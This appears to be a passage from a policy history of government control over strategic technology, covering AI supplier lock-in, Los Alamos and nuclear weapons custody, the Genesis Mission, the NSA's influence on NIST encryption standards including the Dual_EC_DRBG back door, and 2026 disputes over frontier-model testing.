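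The example leaves out time. The older copy does not improve, so the ministry falls further behind with each new release and will eventually have to bargain again. The example also treats all tasks as equally important. If the ten forbidden tasks are the ones the ministry cares about most, the table makes the commercial model look better than it is.

### Lock-in and capture

A ministry's bargaining position usually weakens after it has chosen a supplier. The economist Oliver Williamson traced this to investments that are useful with only one partner. Before a ministry signs, several suppliers compete for its business. Afterwards it trains staff, obtains security approvals and writes software around one product, and much of that work is of little use with any other.

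Suppose two suppliers each charge 100 a year, and after two years with one of them, switching would cost the ministry 60. That supplier can charge almost 160 for the next year before switching becomes cheaper. It may instead keep the price at 100 and use its advantage to refuse a contract clause it dislikes. The ministry can protect itself by fixing renewal terms at the start or using two suppliers throughout, though both cost money. The supplier also makes investments tied to its customer, such as engineers with security clearances, but these matter less to a firm that earns most of its income elsewhere.

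In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a polemical preprint, Grogan (2026) argues that AI models create little lock-in because a customer can switch from one to another in an afternoon. He argues that the real lock-in is to cloud companies, because large stores of data are slow and expensive to move, customers build cloud services into every layer of their systems, and a new supplier may need years to get approval for classified work. Grogan is probably right that clouds are harder to replace than models, but an afternoon is far too optimistic for classified work. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and Vincent reported in September that the department aimed to move the last classified work to other models by October, although some of the delay may have been planned.

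A captured ministry no longer wants to leave its supplier, because it has come to see the public interest as the industry does. This differs from lock-in, where the ministry wants to leave but cannot afford to. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

A strong department can also build up the lobby that later captures it. Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold studied the US Agriculture Department, whose foresters and scientists impressed Carpenter. Its experts shaped the New Deal farm programmes of the 1930s, rather than simply giving the farm lobbies what they had asked for. But the programmes strengthened the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that dominated federal farm policy after 1936. Established commercial farmers defeated later planning efforts, especially those that would have redistributed wealth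 or power. This fits Carpenter's view that an agency needs varied allies to stay independent.

An AI programme could also be captured without any official acting corruptly. The Pentagon already invites firms, through its contracts, to comment on its AI strategy, and officials who hear mostly from suppliers may come to share their view of what the department needs. Capture is harder to detect than lock-in because a captured ministry does not complain about its suppliers.

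### Work that contractors may not do

US procurement rules forbid agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions". The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as work so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do it. Examples in the White House budget office's 2011 guidance include commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and setting an agency's policy. Contractors may still gather information and draw up options, provided that an official can overrule them.

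This rule is hard to apply to AI. An officer who approves 300 of a model's recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each one. Formally the officer has made 300 decisions, but the supplier's product may have determined nearly all of them. The 2011 guidance warns agencies about a similar problem with human contractors, whose work can be so extensive or so close to final that it pre-empts the official's decision. But the agency has to judge when that has happened, and an agency without expert staff may not notice.

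The rule is also aimed at contractors who take on governmental functions. A firm whose model refuses certain tasks is not doing that, even if the refusal affects what the government can do.

### State command or continued private control

Grogan predicts that governments will take command of AI. He argues that, at least for national security work, they have taken control of every technology with both civilian and military uses that materially changed the balance of power. His examples are space launch, telecommunications, cryptography, governments' classified networks, which are separate from the internet, and nuclear weapons, which no private firm may develop. He also considers open models a means of state control, since a government can run them without the vendor's consent.

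Not all of his examples support such a firm conclusion. Nuclear weapons began as a wartime government programme, whereas private companies built the telephone networks and the state regulated them later. Grogan himself writes that cryptography spread beyond the regulators' reach after the government demanded access to the keys, which sounds like a defeat for the state. He also says that capable models have become cheap to make. If so, any government can have its own, but so can everyone else, whereas nuclear controls depended heavily on materials that were scarce and hard to produce.

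Some of his claims about the industry already look doubtful. He wrote in March that open models had caught up with closed ones for most tasks, but in April the NSA was using Anthropic's closed Mythos model, which suggests that the agency saw an advantage in it. He also expected public investors to value AI firms far less generously than private investors had. Anthropic's huge share sale in November does not fit well with the collapse he described, though it does not prove that the firm will make lasting profits.

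The opposite prediction is that firms will stay in charge because they own the models, employ the researchers and control the computing power. Grogan quotes a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that training a frontier model would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026, which a superpower could afford. Hiring the researchers would be harder, for the reasons Skocpol gives. Much of the computing power belongs to cloud companies that have also invested in the model makers. By Grogan's account, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft had reportedly put about $13 billion into OpenAI. If private control lasts, the cloud companies may have as much influence as the firms whose models the government uses.

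Ownership protects a firm only as far as the law does, which weakens this prediction. A government can restrict a firm's exports, and under the Defense Production Act an American president can direct private production for national defence. Firms can sue or lobby, but they have no comparable power over the state.

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic showed that the department could shut a firm out, but not that it could make the firm build what the department wanted. The evidence for state command would be much stronger if a firm changed its model or handed over its weights under legal compulsion while most of its researchers stayed on, if government staff trained a leading model on government machines, or if a licensing system actually stopped a firm from releasing a leading model.

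Private control would look more likely if a ministry publicly rejected a firm's terms but later accepted them because it found no adequate substitute. It would also look more likely if a firm withdrew its model from a security agency without suffering for it, or if a government project kept losing researchers to private rivals. Contracts that allow all lawful uses are ambiguous evidence, because the firm may have given way or may never have objected.

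Both predictions could be partly right. Krasner found that the American government was most independent of business in foreign and military affairs, so it might control how its forces use AI while firms continue to decide which models to build and when to release them.

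## Atomic weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in science, and also owns the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, the oldest of these, belonged first to the Army and then to a civilian commission, and now belongs to the department, but contractors have always employed its scientists. Its history therefore shows how much changing the owner changes who is in control.

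### From the Army to a civilian commission

In September 1942 General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. He answered to a small committee and to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and hardly anyone else could question him. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington state. Stimson told him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned the full story only in April 1945, after he became president.

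Groves had legal authority and money, but he had to look outside the Army for people who understood nuclear physics. The University of California employed the staff at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Groves wanted to make the Los Alamos scientists Army officers, but leading physicists objected. One of them, Robert Bacher, said his letter accepting the job would also serve as his resignation if the laboratory became military. Groves had to bargain with the scientists because he could not replace them, and the laboratory never became military.

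The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the development, manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, by the historian Wellerstein (2012), explains that supporters of the Act feared military control would bring an arms race and bypass democracy. The AEC also gained broad powers over nuclear science. According to Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the Act required the FBI to investigate all scientists and contractors who wanted access to the commission's nuclear information.

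### How the armed forces got the bombs

Under an exception in the Act, the president could "from time to time" direct the AEC to give weapons to the armed forces. Truman turned down a military request for custody in 1948. In early 1953 the AEC still held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. By 1961 the stockpile had grown to some 18,000, and the military had 90% of them.

Wellerstein finds no single decision behind this change. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training. In April 1951 he sent a few complete weapons to Guam without first consulting the AEC. By September 1952 he had agreed that the Defense Department should have custody of all bombs kept abroad, and of any it needed at home. The Pentagon wanted the rest as well. Its *Statement by the Acting Secretary of Defense* argued that the armed forces could not be ready to fight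 without custody of every completed weapon.

The AEC resisted giving the military custody of nuclear weapons only unevenly, according to its own account, which a White House aide forwarded to President Kennedy's national security adviser (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). In 1954 its chairman proposed keeping custody of the weapons being sent to military bases, but the commission then agreed with the Defense Secretary to give them up. In 1955 it objected to handing over thermonuclear weapons, and Eisenhower let it keep the most powerful ones. In April 1956, however, he ordered the whole stockpile to pass to the military automatically in an emergency. The commission made no concerted effort to defend civilian custody after that.

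Changes in bomb design also favoured military custody. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which the AEC could keep while the military held the rest. Later designs sealed the core inside, so whoever held the bomb also held the core. Wellerstein cautions against overstating this factor, because engineers could have designed the weapons differently if civilian custody had been the priority.

The armed forces beat the AEC by persuading presidents, who approved each large transfer. The episode is therefore poor evidence of bureaucratic autonomy in Carpenter's sense, which requires politicians to defer to an agency against their own wishes. Eisenhower gave up some of his own control in 1957, when he authorised field commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain situations without his explicit approval.

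### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

The AEC kept the Army's system of contractors, and the Energy Department inherited it in 1977. Under a management and operating contract, the government owns the land, buildings, equipment and nuclear material, and a contractor runs the laboratory. Congress sets the budget. The department decides what work it wants, and the contractor hires the scientists, buys the supplies and picks a director, whom the department must approve. The department repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee, part of which depends on an annual grade.

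The fee gives the department only modest influence. Suppose a laboratory costs $4 billion a year and its contractor can earn a fee of up to $50 million (the numbers are invented). A grade bad enough to halve the fee would cost the contractor $25 million, or about 0.6% of the laboratory's annual budget.

Losing the contract is a much more serious threat. In 2003, after security and accounting scandals at Los Alamos, the Energy Secretary decided to open the contract to competition for the first time. The University of California, which had held it for sixty years, kept a share by forming a consortium with the engineering company Bechtel and other firms. The consortium took over in 2006, and the laboratory kept most of its scientists, along with its buildings, computers and weapon designs.

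The department can overrule the contractor on most matters, and it can stop work it considers unsafe. But the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) report every year on whether the weapons still work and whether the country needs to test them, and the law requires the Energy and Defense secretaries to pass these reports to the president unaltered. The secretaries may add comments, but few of their staff know enough about weapon design to contradict a director with much confidence.

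### The Soviet project under Beria

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government put the Soviet bomb project under a new Special Committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services. The committee's members were mostly party leaders and industrial managers, with two physicists, Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. A new body, the First Chief Directorate, managed the mines, factories and laboratories.

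Beria had advantages that Groves lacked. He could use prison labour, and his spies had obtained details of the American bomb, which only a handful of Soviet scientists were allowed to see. He knew the Americans had tested the design, so he could check his experts' work against it despite his ignorance of physics, which political chiefs can rarely do. He still needed the physicists. Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, and left the committee at the end of 1945. Kapitsa later lost his institute but was not imprisoned. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

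Beria's power over the project depended on his position in the leadership, and it ended with his arrest on 26 June 1953, less than four months after Stalin's death. The leadership abolished the Special Committee the same day and moved the project into a new ministry, which was given the deliberately bland name Medium Machine Building. Kurchatov and the other scientists kept working, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August.

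At a party meeting in July, Beria's former colleagues accused him of having approved that test without telling them. If this was true, the security chief had been making major decisions without the government's knowledge. But his accusers needed to justify his arrest, so they had reason to make him look out of control. The speed of the takeover is stronger evidence of who controlled the programme. Beria had run it for eight years, but he could not keep it once the other leaders turned on him, and the laboratories could go on working without him.

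### A semi-autonomous agency

In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen American warhead secrets, Congress moved the weapons laboratories into a new agency within the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which opened in March 2000. The agency was "semi-autonomous", which meant that the Energy Secretary could direct its staff only through its administrator, and other department officials could not direct them at all. President Clinton disliked the arrangement, and when he signed the law he told his Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, to do the administrator's job himself. The agency did not get its own administrator until mid-2000.

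Fourteen years later a panel appointed by Congress judged that the "NNSA experiment" had failed. Its chairmen, a former head of Lockheed Martin and a retired admiral, described duplicated work, confused authority and weak accountability in their testimony (Augustine and Mies, in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*). Too many people in the department and the agency could stop essential work, and others often ignored or reversed the decisions of the people responsible for doing it. Trust between the government and the laboratories' contractors had also eroded over two decades. Contracts and fees encouraged officials to check individual transactions in detail instead of judging results.

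According to *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* (Jacobson, 2014), the panel's final report recommended moving the NNSA back under the Department of Energy. The agency still kept its separate status but made some changes to how it was run, which the National Academies later reviewed.

The NNSA had independence in law but little of what Carpenter thinks makes an agency independent in practice. Augustine and Mies found that it had lost credibility with national leaders and with its customers in the Pentagon, who no longer trusted it to deliver on time and within budget. They praised one part of the agency, Naval Reactors, which develops propulsion for the Navy's nuclear ships. Naval Reactors has long been known for competence, but it also has its own legal charter and a director with an eight-year term, so reputation alone may not explain its success. Their panel put more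 weight on leadership than on structure. In later testimony Mies (2016) called nuclear weapons "orphans" in both Congress and the executive branch. Neglect by its leaders gave the NNSA little freedom, because officials lower down constantly interfered.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and calls for a single platform that links government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Scientists would use the platform to train models for particular fields and automate parts of their research. The administration aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

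Groves's project had its own wartime powers and a vast budget, whereas the Genesis order rests on the president's general authority over the executive branch. The order provides no money and applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". It directs federal officials but cannot oblige OpenAI or Google to supply a model, and a later president could revoke it. In a budget law passed earlier in 2025, Congress had already put $150 million into AI partnerships between the laboratories and private firms (Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025)). But by June 2026 it had not written the mission itself into law, as the mission's director, Darío Gil, was then asking (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)).

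The order divides leadership of the mission between the Energy Department and the White House. The Energy Secretary builds and operates the platform, and he chose Gil, his under secretary for science, to run the mission. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The department proposes the scientific problems to work on, and Kratsios can have the list expanded. When more than 15 agencies joined in July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the mission as "led by the White House", while FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) described it as led by the department. No public dispute has shown whether Gil or Kratsios would prevail.

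The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories supply the Genesis Mission with supercomputers, scientific instruments, specialist data and researchers, while private firms supply chips, cloud computing and general-purpose models. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements with the department (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025)). These agreements may commit the firms to very little. The one described in OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) sets up information sharing and leaves specific projects to later contracts. OpenAI had already gone further at Los Alamos, where its models run on Venado, a supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share.

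### Paying for Genesis

The department announced its first awards, worth $320 million, in December 2025. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that most of the money went to national laboratories. The department then offered a further $293 million to research teams and received more than 5,000 proposals. By October 2026 it had 297 projects under way.

Firms have pledged far more than this, at least nominally. In October eleven companies promised a combined $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google (MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*). These pledges are credits and tools, not cash, and The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House did not say how it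 had calculated their value or over what period the firms would deliver them. A firm that values its credits at the price customers pay can promise a large sum at a much smaller cost to itself. Amazon's credits last up to three years, which gives researchers time to build their work around its cloud, so some may find it hard to leave when the credits run out.

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the department's new AI and quantum office, which would buy supercomputers. The request took that money from the Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research (House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Both chambers refused the request. The House bill gave the new office nothing, and a Senate draft allowed up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In an interview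 for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

A year after the order, the department had unveiled the platform, the consortium had grown to around 70 organisations, and teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. The department was still funded at the previous year's levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. "We are limited by funding", Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

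### Controlling the research but not the models

Besides convening firms, the department chooses the projects and decides who may use the platform and the data. Companies lead only 19 of the first 278 projects, compared with 168 led by universities and 87 by government laboratories (The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*). The department has said that anything produced for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean that researchers can switch suppliers. It is also better placed than most ministries to judge what it is getting, because it employs, through its contractors, thousands of scientists who can assess a model's answers about fusion or metallurgy.

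The department has less control over the general-purpose models. When the government replaced the contractor at Los Alamos, it kept the staff, machines and designs, but if it stopped working with OpenAI or Anthropic, the firm would keep its researchers and its model. The laboratories could train their own scientific models and might keep running a copy already installed on their computers, but they would not get the firm's next version. The department therefore faces a trade-off between competence and control that its usual contracts avoid. Research teams also usually keep ownership of the inventions they produce under Genesis, while the government gets the right to use them (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*).

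No firm is known to have refused the Energy Department anything important, so outsiders cannot tell how such a dispute would end. Anthropic made its October pledge to Genesis two weeks after an appeals court upheld one version of the Pentagon's ban on the firm, which is weak evidence that the Energy Department could keep a partner the Pentagon had rejected.

Of the five means of control, the president holds legal authority over the programme, and Congress has shown that it controls much of the money. The department has the scientific data and the staff to judge results. The firms know their models best and decide who gets the new ones. On this evidence, a civilian ministry controls the research programme, but for frontier models it depends on firms that have so far found it worthwhile to take part.

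The Pentagon could become a rival for control of the Genesis Mission. Its officials planned to put more than $1.3 billion into the mission in fiscal 2027, nearly three times what the Senate draft would give the Energy Department for it. The $1.3 billion may include quantum and biotechnology work that the Pentagon would have funded anyway. But the mission already includes designing nuclear weapon components, and if most of the new money comes from the Pentagon, it will probably have more say over which problems come first.

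## The NSA, NIST and encryption standards

The Energy Department can call on thousands of scientists to judge the AI models it uses in research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has never had comparable expertise in cryptography. NIST has set encryption standards for unclassified federal computers since the 1970s, but the NSA has employed far more of the experts who can judge whether they are sound. Companies around the world also adopt these standards, so a flaw in one can expose people well beyond the US government. The NSA had reasons to want both strong and weak standards, because it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. NIST and the NSA are now also at odds over who should test frontier models.

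### The 56-bit key

In 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for an encryption method that all federal agencies could use for unclassified data. It received few replies, asked again in 1974, and chose a method from IBM after consulting the NSA. IBM's method became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. An attacker who can try them all will find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find. Lucifer, the IBM design behind DES, used 128-bit keys, and critics accused the NSA of forcing IBM to weaken the standard.

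The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made the decisions, but also that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to a passage reproduced by SolarSPELL, a digital library, and apparently taken from a declassified NSA history, the NSA pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

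Experts disagreed about how much protection 56 bits gave. At a workshop in 1976, the bureau's officials said their own machines would take 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10–12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine would take only a day. Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted considered DES adequate for five to ten years, but the government did not withdraw support for it until 2004.

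The NSA has a better defence on another part of the design, the S-boxes, which are the eight lookup tables DES uses to scramble data. IBM would not publish all its reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected a back door, a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew of it read the messages. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it unusually well.

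The attacker obtains encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the same parts of the key into both messages before they reach the tables, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the two. The attacker can then follow the difference through the tables without knowing the key. If a table turns one difference into another too often, the attacker can gradually work out the key from the pattern.

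Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that he and his IBM colleagues had known of this attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, they kept their reasons secret because publishing them would have taught the technique to other countries. An attacker using the technique against the finished standard would have had to get the target's machine to encrypt more than a quadrillion bytes of chosen text.

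Coppersmith mentions only "technical advice" from the NSA, whereas the passage in SolarSPELL says the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, also credits the NSA for them in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that includes separate reports by seven outside experts. But Felten knew of no technical reason for the shorter key and thought it might be an early sign of the agency's mixed motives. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the seven, pointed out that a shorter key made DES easier to build into the chips of the day. In a 1992 statement carried by the PRIVACY Forum, an online digest, the NSA denied ever imposing a weakness on DES.

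The two changes could also have served a single purpose. Better tables protected Americans from a shortcut a foreign mathematician might find, while a short key let whoever had the most computing power, probably the NSA, break the standard.

### A directive, an Act and a memorandum

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the security of military and civilian information systems under one steering committee. An NSA official later wrote in a memo that his agency had "engineered" the directive, which he said made the NSA's director responsible for all US information systems and removed the standards bureau from the work. The memo is listed on *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, read the directive more narrowly. In testimony summarised in *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985,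 H.R. 2889* (1985), GAO said the directive did not cover sensitive information that was not critical to national security, and did not divide responsibilities between the Pentagon and civilian agencies.

On paper, the Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified federal information, with technical advice from the NSA where appropriate. The Commerce Secretary would issue the standards, and only the president could overrule them. He had to do so personally and notify two congressional committees.

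In March 1989 the heads of the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the Act. It created a working group with three members from each agency, which would review new security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Commerce and Defense secretaries, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. Neither agency could act on the issue until it was resolved.

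NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, said that the agreement provided "a structure for discussions" when national security and civilian concerns conflicted (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989)). But the GAO's Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that the memorandum seemed to give the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. Under the memorandum, the president could block a standard before the Commerce Secretary had issued it, without the notice to Congress that the Act required. NIST also promised to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without checking them itself.

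NIST replied that the working group had no power to approve standards and would review only proposed research. Socolar thought that even that review would let the NSA delay projects that NIST considered justified. Each agency had three votes, so neither could outvote the other, but a deadlock hurt NIST more because it needed to publish standards to do its job, while the NSA could often do without a new one. Socolar also acknowledged that the memorandum's wording might matter less than whether the Commerce Secretary exercised firm control. A revised memorandum in 2010 dropped the 60-day procedure but kept the early review.

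In February 1991, NIST assured other federal agencies that the Act and a new classified directive had clarified the division of responsibilities (NIST, 1991). In August it proposed a standard for digital signatures, which show who sent an electronic message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST did not mention at first that the NSA had developed the method but later admitted it, according to a statement published by EPIC. The method could sign messages but not keep them secret, and many in the industry suspected that the NSA had wanted to slow the spread of encryption. Companies mostly used a rival method, RSA, which did both.

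### Clipper and the open competitions

In 1993 the government openly proposed a way into encrypted telephone calls. AT&T had been about to sell a device that scrambled calls with DES, but it switched to the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA algorithm with a longer, 80-bit key. Two government agencies, one of them NIST, would each hold part of a master key and release it when a court authorised a wiretap. The NSA and the FBI promoted the scheme, and NIST turned it into a federal standard without publishing the algorithm. Manufacturers could export Clipper devices with few restrictions, unlike DES devices.

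Businesses and some members of Congress fought the plan, and it was defunct by the early 2000s. In the 2014 review, Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and one of RSA's inventors, called the standard a double failure because it was technically flawed and had little political support. The NSA had both the expertise and the government's backing this time, but customers did not want a telephone to which the government held the key.

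NIST then showed that it could get expertise elsewhere by holding a public competition to replace DES. Cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and tried to break each other's. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, and the NSA later accepted it for classified data too. Even NIST's critics regard this competition as a model.

### How a random-number generator can hide a back door

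Encryption needs secret keys that nobody can guess, so computers make them with random-number generators. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages, however strong the encryption is. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. The NSA had supplied two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG. It came with two fixed public values, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve.

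Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number, s. In simplified terms, at each step it multiplies the point Q by s to produce its output, and the point P by s to get the next secret number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover s from the result.

Suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a private number d and then set P = d × Q. That person can take an output and multiply it by d:

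d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

Multiplying the output by d gives the generator's next secret number, which reveals everything it will produce from then on. For example, with ordinary numbers, if Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 15. If the current secret number s is 7, the output is 7 times 5, or 35, and the next secret number is 7 times 15, or 105. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and knows d can multiply them to get 105. Anyone could also divide 35 by 5 to find s, but nobody knows a practical way to do this on the curve. For the same reason, people who see only P and Q cannot work out d or tell whether anyone else knows it.

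The real generator dropped a few bits of each output. The smallest version dropped 16, so an eavesdropper would have to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. In 2006 researchers found that the output was not quite random. NIST could have fixed this by dropping more bits, which would also have made the back door impractical, because every dropped bit doubles the number of guesses. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* describes another obstacle for an eavesdropper in the 2006 version. A March 2007 revision removed it, possibly for an innocent reason.

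There was little reason to choose this generator on its merits. It was much slower than the alternatives and its output was more biased (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*).

### Warnings and withdrawal

NIST staff asked about the origin of the points P and Q in October 2004. A contractor replied that the NSA had told it not to discuss the matter. By 2005, members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard knew that the points could hide a back door. Two cryptographers had also applied by then for a patent that described how to avoid it. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that it wanted existing devices to remain eligible for government certification.

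NIST compromised by letting users generate their own points, but it discouraged them from doing so and still required certified products to include the NSA's points. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review panel, thought the argument about existing devices was very weak. Two machines can exchange encrypted messages even if they generate their random numbers differently, so NIST could have allowed other points without disrupting anything.

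In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. Responding to a magazine column on the subject, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number and no plans to withdraw the generator. More than 50 certified products eventually included the generator, and some versions of a widely sold software library used it by default.

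In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to influence standards and insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed it from its draft standard. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output. Felten considered a back door highly likely and Rivest almost certain, while Lipner saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage in the history that NIST presented.

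### What the 2014 review found

At the time of the decision, NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the generator. Its few cryptographers had worked on the other three generators, which they understood better. NIST staff blamed misplaced trust in the NSA, poor records and a closed circle of colleagues. One of them told the reviewers that NIST should have asked whether to approve a design that could contain a back door, instead of asking whether it did contain one.

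NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more experts and be able to reject the NSA's advice. It also wanted NIST's leaders to seek changes to the legal duty to consult the NSA where it hindered good standards. Rivest suggested starting with a team of about 40 cryptographers. None of the seven experts thought NIST should stop listening to the NSA, which had also improved an early standard for checking whether data had been altered. The review depended partly on the NSA, which had to clear its correspondence with NIST for release, and several of the experts wrote their reports without seeing the correspondence. NIST adopted new procedures in 2016 (NIST).

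In the delegation model, a ministry knows how far an agency's aims differ from its own and decides how much to delegate. NIST seems to have misjudged this difference, because it treated the NSA as a colleague with the same aims. The NSA's reputation for unique skill, one of Carpenter's conditions for autonomy, made the mistake easier. But the NSA does not answer to NIST, so the episode shows its influence over another ministry's agency. The Defense Secretary or the president may have approved of what the NSA was doing, so the episode does not show that it escaped their control.

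NIST could have removed the generator at any time after 2006, and it acted within days of the leaked documents appearing. The law gave NIST authority over civilian standards, but the NSA held the expertise and the crucial information, so NIST did not use that authority for seven years.

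## The contest over who tests frontier models for the US government

NIST accepted a suspect random-number generator partly because it had too few experts to check the NSA's work. NIST had a better claim to expertise in frontier AI, because its testing office, CAISI, had examined models since the Biden administration, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and the leading firms were used to dealing with it. In 2026 the White House nevertheless gave the NSA the lead role in judging how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

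### A deleted announcement

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and CAISI had renegotiated both to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. The agreements allowed CAISI to assess models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five firms took part voluntarily. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days.

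The announcement disappeared from the website within days. Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cites sources who say the White House asked for its removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff had to take the page down without learning why, so perhaps only their managers heard the reason. The agreements seem to have survived, and months later people in the industry were still citing them as a reason to let CAISI lead the government's testing.

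### The fight inside the administration

The argument over testing grew more urgent in April, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. According to The Next Web, Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Some national security officials concluded that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

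Commerce officials replied that firms would stop volunteering their models if spy agencies did the testing, and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. A third group of aides disliked both plans because they thought any regulation would slow American companies. A participant told the Washington Post that the struggle between Commerce and the security officials was a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The proposal for a new centre came from a White House office, although the Post's headline describes the spy agencies as seeking more influence. The agencies may have encouraged the proposal privately, but that is much harder to establish.

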